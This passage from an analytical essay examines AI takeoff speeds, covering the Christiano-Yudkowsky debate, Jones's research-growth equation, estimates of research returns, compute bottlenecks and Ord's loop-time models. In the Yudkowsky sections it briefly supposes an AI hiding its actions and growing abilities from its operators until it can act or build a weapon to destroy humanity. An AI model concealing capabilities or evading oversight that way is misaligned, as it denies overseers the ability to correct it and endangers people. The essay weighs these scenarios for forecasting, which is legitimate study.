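Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps can also make a danger look too small. Splitting one step into ten lowers the combined probability unless each smaller step gets a higher probability, as it should. There may also be other routes to the same outcome. If three independent routes each had a 33% chance of leading to disaster, the chance that at least one did would be about 70%. And a sceptic who gets the figure down to 33% has still left a risk large enough to justify precautions.

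A slippery-slope argument is sound when there is a known reason why each step makes the next more likely, a reason why people won't stop partway, and enough certainty at each step to support the conclusion. In AI research, competition might provide the first two. A company that saves money by checking less of its AI-written code has a reason to check even less next time, and its rivals have a reason to copy it.

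The argument is a fallacy when it assumes that what could follow will follow, or that nobody can draw a line where no sharp one exists. No exact speed separates safe from dangerous driving, yet a town can set a limit of 50 kilometres an hour and enforce it. Governments could similarly choose a level of AI ability that triggers outside tests, even if the level is somewhat arbitrary, but the hard part is getting every developer to respect it.

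By this standard, arguing straight from TensorFlow to a takeover is a fallacy, because nothing about one release makes a later release start acting on its own. The argument about research is better, since automating one task frees time and money for automating the next. Its last step is the weakest, because even if AI did all the research and far surpassed people, it would take a separate argument to show that the AI would have harmful aims or that people could not control it.

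Cegłowski distrusted people who reach extreme conclusions through "a long chain of abstract reasoning" and feel sure of them. But he began his talk with a long chain of reasoning that he respected. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos calculated whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire and concluded that it could not. They could trust the answer because they understood the laws governing nuclear reactions fairly well. A long argument can be sound if people can check each step, but for AI they mostly can't. That should lower confidence both in the prediction of disaster and in any detailed argument that disaster will not happen.

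The slippery slope argument requires gradual steps, so it can't describe the same future as the argument that one missing insight could produce a sudden takeoff. If everything depends on one insight, the earlier tools are not steps towards disaster, and restricting them may achieve little. If progress is gradual, people can expect warnings, and the danger is that they will ignore them.

Someone can still hold both arguments as alternatives. Suppose they give gradual progress a 70% chance, with a one-in-three risk of disaster, and sudden progress a 30% chance, with a one-in-two risk. The total risk of disaster is then about 38%. But switching arguments whenever someone objects would be a mistake, because evidence for gradual progress should lower the probability of sudden progress.

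### Four years before one

Paul Christiano made an influential case for gradual progress in a 2018 essay. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, people had usually been vague about what would count as takeoff. Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if the world's economic output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He expected this to happen, and also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

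World output now grows nearly 3% a year, doubling about every 25 years. Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be an enormous upheaval, because doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, far faster than the modern world economy has ever grown.

He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. That AI would already transform the world, affecting growth and military power nearly as much. Most inventions have followed this pattern, with nuclear weapons as the main exception. Developers also have strong incentives to find and sell useful abilities as soon as they can, so he did not expect a large, easy improvement to go unused for long.

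A slow takeoff would make AI matter earlier than a fast one, because weak systems would change the economy before strong ones existed. Yudkowsky objected that this assumes superintelligence would arrive at the same time in both cases, which need not be true.

Even a slow takeoff might feel sudden to people living through it. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on LessWrong, considers AI that can fully replace human workers and whose output triples every year. Suppose human output also grows by 3% a year and the two are equal, at 100 each, in year 0:

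| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth since the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 89 | 1 | 90 | |
| −3 | 92 | 4 | 95 | 6% |
| −2 | 94 | 11 | 105 | 11% |
| −1 | 97 | 33 | 130 | 24% |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 53% |
| 1 | 103 | 300 | 403 | 102% |

Total output more than doubles in the four years before year 0 and doubles again in the following year, so this counts as a slow takeoff by Christiano's test. Yet two years before year 0, AI produces only about a tenth of total output. If AI output instead grew tenfold each year, the economy would grow by only about a quarter in the four years before its first one-year doubling, and the takeoff would count as fast. AI output grows at a steady rate in both cases.

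Later work on gradual progress reached similar conclusions about speed. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year. The essay compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slopes are continuous but still deadly.

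### Gradual causes and sudden effects

Yudkowsky answered Christiano's essay section by section in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He accepted that a slightly worse system would come before a very powerful one, but denied that the worse system would have nearly the same effect or would necessarily exist long before the powerful one.

Yudkowsky argued that a system with 19 of 20 crucial insights need not have 95% of the ability of one with all 20. AlphaGo added little to earlier AI methods, yet it played Go far better than the trend had suggested. A year before Bitcoin, nobody had launched a currency with 95% of its ideas and attracted a tenth of its transactions. These examples show that big jumps happen, but not how often, because he chose them for being jumps. Christiano replied that AlphaGo appeared when too few people were interested in the problem to fill in the intermediate steps,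 and that this would change if investors put trillions of dollars into AI.

Yudkowsky also expected conditions in the surrounding world to turn gradual improvements in AI into sudden effects. An AI that could hide only 95% of its actions from its operators would have a reason to wait, and might act once it could hide them all. Regulation could have a similar effect, because AI might be able to drive cars or design vaccines for years before governments let it do so widely. He therefore expected ordinary economic growth of about 5% a year until a superintelligent AI killed everyone, with no four-year doubling of output first.

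If he is right about regulation, world output is a poor warning signal, since AI could become dangerous while the economy still looks normal. This is a good objection to the test, but a weaker one to the claim that AI itself will improve gradually, because regulators can keep a capable system off the roads without preventing its developers from seeing what it can do. The possibility that an AI would hide its abilities from its developers is harder to answer. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the example of an AI whose IQ is 200 and doubles every six months. If it needed an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity, it would have to hide its progress for only a year.

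Christiano wrote that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that a nuclear chain reaction behaves very differently at a multiplication factor of 0.999 than at 1.001. But in the toy process, two loops this close to the threshold stay close together for dozens of rounds.

In a nuclear reaction, 100 rounds take very little time. If each round of AI improvement took a month, 100 rounds would take more than eight years, and people could watch the whole process.

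Yudkowsky also argued that the mediocre stage might be brief. People took about 10,000 years, which is very little time for evolution, to go from being poor at improving their mental tools to barely being able to build AI. By analogy, he thought mediocre self-improvement might come only a month, or even an hour, before great self-improvement. This conversion is arbitrary, since nothing suggests that evolution and AI research should progress at proportionate speeds. If the 500 million years since complex animals appeared are matched to the roughly 67 years of AI research up to 2022, 10,000 years becomes half a day, and the seven million years that separate humans from their common ancestor with chimpanzees become almost a year.

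The Astral Codex Ten essay sided with Christiano on this point because AI had already begun to help with AI research. Codex, an OpenAI model that wrote code, probably made it a little easier without leading to superintelligence within days. The essay also argued that AI could do two thirds of the research before it could do all of it, just as interns can do much of a laboratory's work but still need a brilliant professor for some problems.

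A gradual rise in that share could still produce a sharp rise in speed. By Amdahl's law, research would go three times as fast if AI did two thirds of the work instantly, ten times as fast at 90% and a hundred times as fast at 99%. The last few percentage points would add more speed than all the earlier ones, provided nothing else, such as computing power, limited the research. Even if Christiano is right that AI's contribution will grow steadily, people could find the final stage too fast to manage.

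The two men disagreed less than their reputations suggested. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave his four-year doubling a 69% chance, down about 4% after the debate.

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a prediction that would show which of them was right. Christiano expected steady growth, and Yudkowsky expected steady growth until everyone suddenly died, so years of smooth trends would fit both views. They eventually bet on when an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky thought an early win was only slightly more likely than Christiano did, so neither result could do much to settle the argument.

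## Diminishing returns and the research growth equation, 2017 to 2026

Christiano and Yudkowsky had found no measurement that would settle their dispute, but economists had a possible one. They had long studied how much progress a given amount of research brings, and in 1995 Charles Jones put the relationship into an equation. In 2017, he applied growth theory to AI with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones. Later writers on self-improvement adapted the 1995 equation, in which whether progress accelerates depends on two numbers that people can try to estimate.

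### Duplicated effort and harder ideas

Jones's equation is:

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)

In work on AI, A is usually software efficiency, the amount of useful work a given amount of computing power can do. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β reflects ideas getting harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, δL^λ/A^β. If β is 0.5, the growth rate with the same researchers falls by about 29% each time A doubles.

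With a fixed number of human researchers, percentage growth slows for any β above zero. To keep it steady, a field must keep adding researchers. When λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, it needs about 1.8 times as many each time A doubles.

AI could supply them. Suppose it does research as well as people do, and a company runs it on a fixed amount of computing power, C. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = CA. Ord substitutes this into Jones's equation and gets:

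dA/dt = δC^λA^(1+λ−β)

Since δ and C are constant, this is Moravec's equation with a growth exponent of p = 1 + λ − β. Solomonoff's 1985 feedback loop corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 0, which makes p = 2. Growth accelerates when p is above 1, which happens exactly when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when the returns ratio, r = λ/β, is above 1.

If research effort grows at a constant percentage rate, efficiency eventually grows r = λ/β times as fast, so it doubles r times whenever cumulative effort doubles. Once AI does the research, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the effort that goes into the next one. If r is above 1, each doubling then takes less time than the last, and progress accelerates.

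In the table below, the first doubling of efficiency takes six months in every case.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.6, β = 0.6 | λ = 0.6, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns ratio, r | 1.2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Growth exponent, p | 1.1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 7% shorter | the same | 15% longer |
| Time to a thousandfold gain | 3.7 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| Time to a millionfold gain | 5.6 years | 10 years | 50 years |
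| Time to a billionfold gain | 6.5 years | 15 years | 212 years |
| In the long run | infinite after 7.5 years | steady exponential growth | slower and slower growth, without a ceiling |

When β is 0.8, growth slows from the start but never reaches a plateau. Efficiency rises roughly with the fifth power of time and still improves a thousandfold in ten years. A plateau requires something the equation leaves out, such as a physical limit on what a fixed set of chips can do.

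The value of r shows whether growth accelerates, but not how quickly. With λ = 1 and β = 0.83, r is still 1.2, but p rises to 1.17 and the infinite point comes after 4.6 years instead of 7.5.

The equation can't show whether AI will reach human ability, because it starts with AI that already does research as well as people. It also models growth in the number of AI researchers, but not in their intelligence. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and regards it as something like a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. That is reasonable if the first AI researchers can make real discoveries, but if they can't, adding more of them may not help. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would have little effect on the world.

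### Fishing in a deep pond

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks people who expect an intelligence explosion have badly underestimated diminishing returns. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The first fish are easy to catch because they live in shallow water and take any bait. The rest are deeper and warier, so each catch takes longer. He argues that this growing difficulty is a feature of "problems, not agents", so replacing human researchers with AI would not remove it.

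Thorstad's main example comes from a 2020 study in which the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared the pace of progress in several fields with the research effort behind it. Chips kept doubling in power roughly every two years between 1971 and 2014, but the semiconductor industry's research productivity fell eighteenfold. Thorstad also cites drug research, where a billion inflation-adjusted dollars yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.

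This is strong evidence that β is above zero. But an intelligence explosion requires only that β be smaller than λ, and the same chip data suggest it was much smaller. If the pace of doubling held steady while productivity fell eighteenfold, research effort must have risen about eighteenfold, which is just over four doublings. Over the same 43 years, chip power doubled about 21 times, so r was about 5. If every doubling of chip power had also doubled the number of researchers, progress would have sped up even though ideas were getting harder to find.

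Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, cites similar figures from Davidson's earlier work, which put r at about 7 for computing hardware in general and about 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022. Eth and Davidson warn that both figures may be too high. A high r for hardware shows that falling research productivity alone can't rule out acceleration, though building factories would still cause delays.

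Thorstad correctly writes that even a small decline in research productivity would become very large over many rounds of self-improvement, but the research workforce would also multiply over those rounds. He says his point concerns what a fixed amount of research achieves, not how much research AI could supply. Whether the extra researchers outweigh the decline in productivity depends on r, which the general principle of diminishing returns does not determine.

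He argues against the hypothesis that AI's general intelligence will keep accelerating until it is orders of magnitude beyond an ordinary person's. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, which means more than a few suggestive considerations. He is willing to grant that AI may approach human intelligence, and he thinks diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. His argument is therefore compatible with AI that passes human ability and then slows down.

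Ord uses a 1960 model of world population to show how badly a fast trend can mislead. Population had been growing faster and faster, and the model implied that it would become infinite in 2026 if the pattern continued. Instead, growth slowed, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Like Sandberg, Ord argues that such an equation can still describe growth well over a large range before it fails. The population example is a good warning against extending a curve indefinitely, but it can't be used to predict when AI's growth would slow.

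Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues covering chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and models of oil reservoirs. In each case, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved at best linearly. He adds that the largest chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, yet few would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

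Whether progress looks steady or accelerating depends partly on the choice of scale. In the Elo system, which rates chess and Go players, every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by ten, so a program whose rating rises linearly is improving its odds exponentially. There is no agreed unit of intelligence that would show which scale is better.

The objection is more serious when applied to Jones's equation. Software that is a million times more efficient could provide a million times as many AI researchers, but it wouldn't make each of them a million times more intelligent. If problem-solving improves only slowly with extra labour, a huge gain in efficiency might raise ability only modestly.

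Thorstad thinks Chalmers and Bostrom did not provide the evidence their claims needed. He objects that Chalmers's example of Turing comes from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, so it can't show that proportionate gains would continue. Bostrom describes a system that reads the whole Library of Congress, but Thorstad notes that humanity already has that knowledge and has made only limited progress with it. These criticisms expose gaps in both arguments but don't show that returns will be too low, which would require measurements of AI research itself.

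Physical limits are harder to dispute. Thorstad observes that the best transistors are only about ten times the diameter of an atom, and that new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Eth and Davidson agree that r must fall to zero at the physical limit for a fixed amount of hardware. Like Chalmers, though, they see no good reason to expect that limit to be just above human ability. Eth and Davidson expect that training the first AI able to automate AI research will take far more computation than a human brain uses while growing up. This suggests that much more efficient learning is possible, but it is weaker evidence about how intelligent a system can become.

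### Counting doublings

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of cumulative research effort, though neither is easy to measure for AI. For example, if the computing power needed for a given test score halves every nine months, efficiency doubles every nine months. If cumulative research effort doubles every twelve months, r is 12/9, or about 1.3.

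Eth and Davidson collected estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. For image recognition, Epoch measured effort by the number of researchers in the field and got a central estimate of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess and 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training. For two other types of problem-solving software, the estimates were 1.1 and 3.5.

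They also made a much rougher estimate of r for algorithms in general. The typical algorithm had improved by about 28% a year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates had grown by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 4.

Their own best guess for r was between 1 and 4. They went above most of Epoch's figures because those covered only the efficiency of training. Better fine-tuning and the software around a model also multiply what it can do, and they thought this might up to double r. New abilities that don't show up as efficiency might double it again. Both adjustments are based on judgement. They then lowered the whole range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of computing power and the question is what happens when that supply stops growing.

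A loop with r below 1 can still be fast for a while. In one of their examples, software first doubles in a month and r is 0.7. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, but software improves about thirtyfold in less than a year. If r is 3 instead, the first doubling still takes a month, and the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Tom Houlden, uses a similar model to simulate progress after AI has automated AI research. In the model, research labour grows in proportion to the level of software, while computing power for experiments stays fixed. Davidson and Houlden put r at 1.2, based on image recognition, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

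Ho and Whitfill measured effort in two ways. Counting published papers gave central estimates of 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for image recognition. They also looked at OpenAI after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on computing about 3.7-fold, while language models became about three times as efficient to train each year.

The value of r calculated from these figures depends on what counts as research effort. On the logarithmic scale that the calculation uses, efficiency grew by 1.1 a year, staff by 0.85 and computing by 1.3. If only staff count as effort, r is 1.1/0.85, or about 1.3. If computing counts for two thirds of the effort and staff for one third, as Ho and Whitfill estimate from how companies divide their spending, total effort grew by about 1.15 a year and r is just below the threshold of 1.

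They also doubt that papers or a few companies' resources are good measures of research effort. Language models rely on residual connections, a technique that came largely from image recognition, so papers on language alone leave out part of the work. OpenAI's researchers also learn from universities, where staff and computing power probably grow more slowly. Including universities would lower the measured growth of effort and raise the estimate of r.

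Algorithmic progress is also hard to measure. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, much of it may come from better training data or from a few changes that help mainly at large scale. If so, thousands of AI researchers working on algorithms might achieve less than the historical trend suggests, because much of that trend depended on good data or larger training runs.

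### Two ratios instead of one

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, criticises a basic assumption behind these estimates, that research labour is a single quantity. This assumption implies that enough mediocre researchers can replace any brilliant one. He finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

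Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency from capability, which he defines as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks very quickly, but research is still limited by how fast people do the rest. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same computing power over more tasks without getting any more AI labour. In his model, an explosion requires a returns ratio above 1 for both.

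He estimates the ratio for efficiency at 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. He divides efficiency growth of 0.92 a year by staff growth of 0.86, again on a logarithmic scale. For capability, he uses tests by the nonprofit METR, which measure the longest tasks, in human working time, that an AI model can complete with a 50% success rate. He assumes that a model that can handle tasks of a given length can handle all shorter ones. He estimates that each doubling of the task length a model can handle automates about 60% of the remaining human work, and that the ratio for capability is 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

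Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of values from the ranges of his inputs. Both ratios were above 1 in 49% of them. He warns that this figure only reflects how he chose the ranges and is not the probability of an explosion. He puts more trust in the finding that efficiency was the lower of the two ratios in 80% of the draws. But that finding also depends on the METR figures, which come from 96 tasks with known human completion times and may not represent the hardest parts of research.

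The figure of 0.92 also combines four estimates that differ widely. Open models became about 3.2 times cheaper to run each year at a fixed score on science questions, after allowing for better hardware. Other studies found that the computation needed for training fell somewhat more slowly for language models and image recognition. But when Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs with and without particular innovations, they found that most of the gains depended on scale, and the rest amounted to only about 9% a year. Dividing these rates by the same staff growth gives values of r from about 0.1 to about 1.4. The combined estimate is close to 1 partly because it averages such different estimates.

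Several estimates now exist. Tadepalli reports the range for chess from a 2024 study by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho.

| Estimate | Based on | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | several fields, with adjustments | none given | 1 to 4, or 0.5 to 2 with fixed hardware |
| Davidson and Houlden | image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
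| Ho and Whitfill | papers on language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | papers on image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | cost of running and training models, company staff | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central values are a little above 1, but nearly all the ranges extend below it. The estimates also share data and methods, so the six rows are not independent evidence. They make acceleration plausible and weaken any confident claim that diminishing returns will stop it. But they can't show that acceleration will happen, especially since computing power grew quickly throughout the periods they cover.

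Computing power may also keep growing during self-improvement. Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek modelled this case in 2026. Tadepalli describes AI in their model as one sector of an economy where advances in one sector feed into others. In Jones's equation with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.8, software progress slows if the chips are fixed. But if computing power doubles every year, software eventually settles into doubling three times a year. A software loop that would slow down on fixed chips could therefore still greatly amplify progress in hardware.

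### Can thinking replace experiments?

If a company had a million AI researchers but only enough chips for the experiments of a thousand, most of the researchers might have little to do. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish this shortage from three others: human labour, computing power to run the AI researchers, and computing power to train the next model. Most of the dispute over software-only acceleration has been about the shortage of computing power for experiments.

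Economists describe how well one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula in which research effort F depends on labour L and computing power for research K:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ reflects how much computing power matters. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γL^(1−γ). The next table shows what happens when the two inputs have equal weight, computing power stays at 1 and the number of researchers grows.

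| Researchers | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1 million | just under 2 | 1,000 | about 250,000 |

If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for missing experiments by thinking harder, and the original condition that r be above 1 still applies. If σ is exactly 1, extra researchers always help, but a shortage of computing power reduces their effect, so r must exceed 1/(1−γ), where γ is the weight of computing power. Ho and Whitfill's estimate that γ is about two thirds would raise the threshold to 3. All their central estimates of r are below 3.

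If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of computing power caps research effort, and progress can accelerate only if ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this condition fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then be enough for an explosion.

The estimate of σ is based on how companies responded to changing prices, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. The resulting σ of 2.58 suggests that labour and computing power easily replace each other.

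But a company that builds larger models may also need larger experiments. If its computing power for research rises tenfold while the training run for its best model grows a hundredfold, it can run only a tenth as many full-size experiments. When Whitfill and Wu measured computing power by the number of full-size experiments it could run, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

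The two estimates cover the same companies but lead to opposite conclusions, and neither is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for how much computing power most of the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the companies used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of full-size experiments never changed, and they say their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

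The first estimate is sensitive to how the price of computing is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different samples and methods, the raw-computing estimate of σ usually stayed well above 1, but it fell to 0.89 when they calculated that price differently. Although they describe this result as similar to the others, a value below 1 in their model rules out an explosion unless ideas get easier to find.

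### How large an experiment has to be

The dispute is now about whether researchers can learn from small experiments what will work in large models. Eth and Davidson are fairly optimistic, noting that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Better software also lets researchers run an experiment of the same quality with less computing power. A large AI workforce could check designs for mistakes, choose the most useful tests and stop each one once its result was clear. It could also concentrate on prompts, fine-tuning and the software around a model, since this work usually needs fewer chips.

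Reducing the compute each experiment needs may help less than this suggests. Whitfill and Wu note that when an improvement makes a small training run more effective, it does the same for the largest one. If researchers always need to test ideas near the size of the best model, the number of tests they can run doesn't change. Predicting how a known design will perform at a larger scale is also different from discovering which new design will work best there.

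Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes research at the University of Chicago that supports the more pessimistic view. His team found that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also need the most computing power to find and confirm. Gundlach's experiments on older designs likewise suggest that scale-dependent changes produced most of the past gains. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that each increase in hardware may have given researchers a new set of easy discoveries, which would stop coming if hardware stopped growing.

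This evidence weakens the case for an intelligence explosion with a fixed supply of chips, but it comes from human researchers who chose their methods when chips were becoming more plentiful. AI researchers with a fixed supply would have more reason to look for ideas that take little compute to test, though nobody knows how many such ideas there are.

A shortage of experiments would also allow a large one-time gain. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Davidson considers a case where σ is about 0.83, so labour can't fully replace computing power. Even then, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about thirty times as fast. At that pace, a decade of progress would take four months. Progress would then slow as ideas became harder to find.

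The thirtyfold figure is the gain starting from today's mix of people and chips. Computing power has recently grown much faster than staff, so companies may have a greater shortage of good researchers than the formula implies, in which case extra labour would help more. It would help less if they are already short of chips.

Ho and Whitfill doubt that more statistics from past research can settle these questions. They propose experiments instead, such as giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and comparing how much each group improves the software. Other experiments could test whether improvements found in small models still work in large ones. The results would provide direct evidence about σ, but a test at the largest scale needs enough computing power to train a leading model, which few organisations have.

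## Loop time, ceilings and plateaus: the mathematics of 2026

The equations in the last section treat progress as continuous, with every small gain speeding up research immediately. In practice, a company has to find an improvement, test it, train a new model and start using it before the improvement speeds up its research. In August 2026, Ord worked out what happens to the equations when self-improvement comes in such rounds.

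Loop time, which Ord calls "generation time", is how long one round of AI development takes. He compares self-improvement to the howl that builds up when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because sound takes that long to cross the gap. Those steps are short enough for a smooth equation to describe the howl well, but a round of AI development can take months or years.

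### Infinity needs ever shorter rounds

In Moravec's equation with a growth exponent of 2, ability that starts at 1 becomes infinite at time 1. If the same growth instead comes in rounds that each last one unit of time, the first round adds 1², which brings ability to 2, and the second adds 2², which brings it to 6. Ability then rises to 42, 1,806 and, after the fifth round, about 3.3 million. This is still extremely fast, but ability is only 2 at time 1, when the smooth curve is infinite. Ability that grows in rounds never becomes infinite, because a finite number of finite gains can't add up to infinity.

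Singular growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date, therefore needs infinitely many rounds in a finite time. Ord proves that it happens when two conditions hold, and only then:

1. The loop times add up to a finite total.
2. The gains add up to more than any finite number.

Loop times of 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on meet the first condition, because they add up to 24 months. The loop times of Solomonoff's researchers also meet it, because the researchers think twice as fast after each doubling of computer speed. If the loop times instead have an infinite sum, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, and ability is still finite on that date.

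Loop times can shrink towards zero and still fail this test. If successive loops take 12, 12/2, 12/3, 12/4 months and so on, the total time grows without limit, although very slowly. The first 10,000 loops take just under ten years. If each loop adds 20% to ability, ability will have grown by a factor of more than 10^790 by then, but it will still be finite and will remain so.

The second condition rules out processes like the earlier one, which levels off at 120 even with infinitely many rounds. But the gains don't have to grow. Adding 10 points every round is enough, and so is adding 10, 10/2, 10/3 and so on.

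Growth in rounds is singular only if both conditions hold. The size of the gains, which decides the outcome in Moravec's equation, therefore has little effect on the result here, as long as the gains don't shrink too quickly. The result depends mostly on how far developers can shorten the loop.

### When rounds stop getting shorter

Ord thinks it very unlikely that loop times can come arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose the first round takes 12 months, each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, and no round can take less than a month. Ability starts at 1, and each round adds 20% to it.

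| Rounds completed | Length of the latest round | Time passed | Time passed if there were no floor | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 1.2 |
| 10 | 4.6 months | 78 months | 78 months | 6.2 |
| 24 | 1.1 months | 110 months | 110 months | 80 |
| 36 | 1 month | 122 months | 117 months | 709 |
| 48 | 1 month | 134 months | 119 months | 6,320 |

Without the floor, the loop times would add up to 120 months, and ability would become infinite after exactly ten years. With the floor, ability is about 410 at that point. The process reaches the floor after 24 rounds. From then on it completes twelve rounds a year, and ability grows exponentially, by a factor of about nine every year.

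The final growth rate depends heavily on the floor. If no round could take less than three months, the process would reach that floor after 14 rounds, with ability up about 13-fold. Ability would then only double each year.

Different kinds of improvement have very different loop times. A new way to print chips can take decades to develop, and a better main training run takes months. An agent can rewrite its own harness in seconds, but Ord expects such quick loops to run out of improvements soon if the model inside the harness stays the same, so they can't set the pace of the whole process for long.

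Adding researchers doesn't always shorten a round either. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, make and test changes in sequence. In AI research, some computations have to wait for earlier ones to finish. More chips let a company run more experiments side by side, but each experiment still takes as long.

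Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, treats the ability to divide up research and recombine the results as a technology that can improve. If this ability improves at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, Jones's equation still gives the right answer. If it improves more slowly, but faster than the technology the researchers are working on, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it only keeps up with ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

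This weakens the argument based on the returns ratio. In Trammell's model, a ratio below 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed inputs, but a ratio above 1 no longer guarantees one. AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people because copies can start with the same knowledge and share every log, so switching from human to machine research could bring a large one-time jump. How far coordination could improve after that is an open question that few researchers have studied. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed period, to find the group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work.

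In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) reach a result like Ord's in a smooth model. They modify Jones's equation so that an improvement adds to research labour only after a fixed deployment time. They prove that any such delay, however short, prevents ability from becoming infinite at a finite date.

Growth can still be explosive. With a three-month delay and a returns ratio of about 1.39, the logarithm of software quality eventually doubles every 6.4 months. At that rate, software that had improved 100-fold by some date would have improved 10,000-fold in total after another 6.4 months, and 100 million-fold 6.4 months after that.

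The example with a one-month floor grows much more slowly than the model of Li and colleagues because its gains stay at 20% a round. In their model, a growing number of AI researchers makes each round's percentage gain larger than the last. Trammell's argument is a reason to doubt that gains could keep growing like that. A minimum loop time therefore rules out infinite growth in a finite time, but it doesn't by itself rule out acceleration.

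### From human pace to a plateau

Ord considers it plausible that each round would improve ability by a roughly constant percentage. Growth would then pass through four phases, ending in a plateau. The table shows these phases for the worked example, with an added ceiling at 10,000 times the starting ability.

| Phase | What happens | In the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Human-paced growth | people do the research, and ability grows exponentially | 20% a year before the loop starts to shorten |
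| Shortening rounds | AI takes over more of the work, and the growth rate climbs | the first 110 months, as growth rises from 20% a year to about ninefold a year |
| Machine-paced growth | rounds are as short as they can get, and growth is exponential again | about 15 months, in which ability rises from 80 to 1,000 |
| Levelling off | ability approaches a ceiling | about two years from 1,000 to 9,000, then ever more slowly towards 10,000 |

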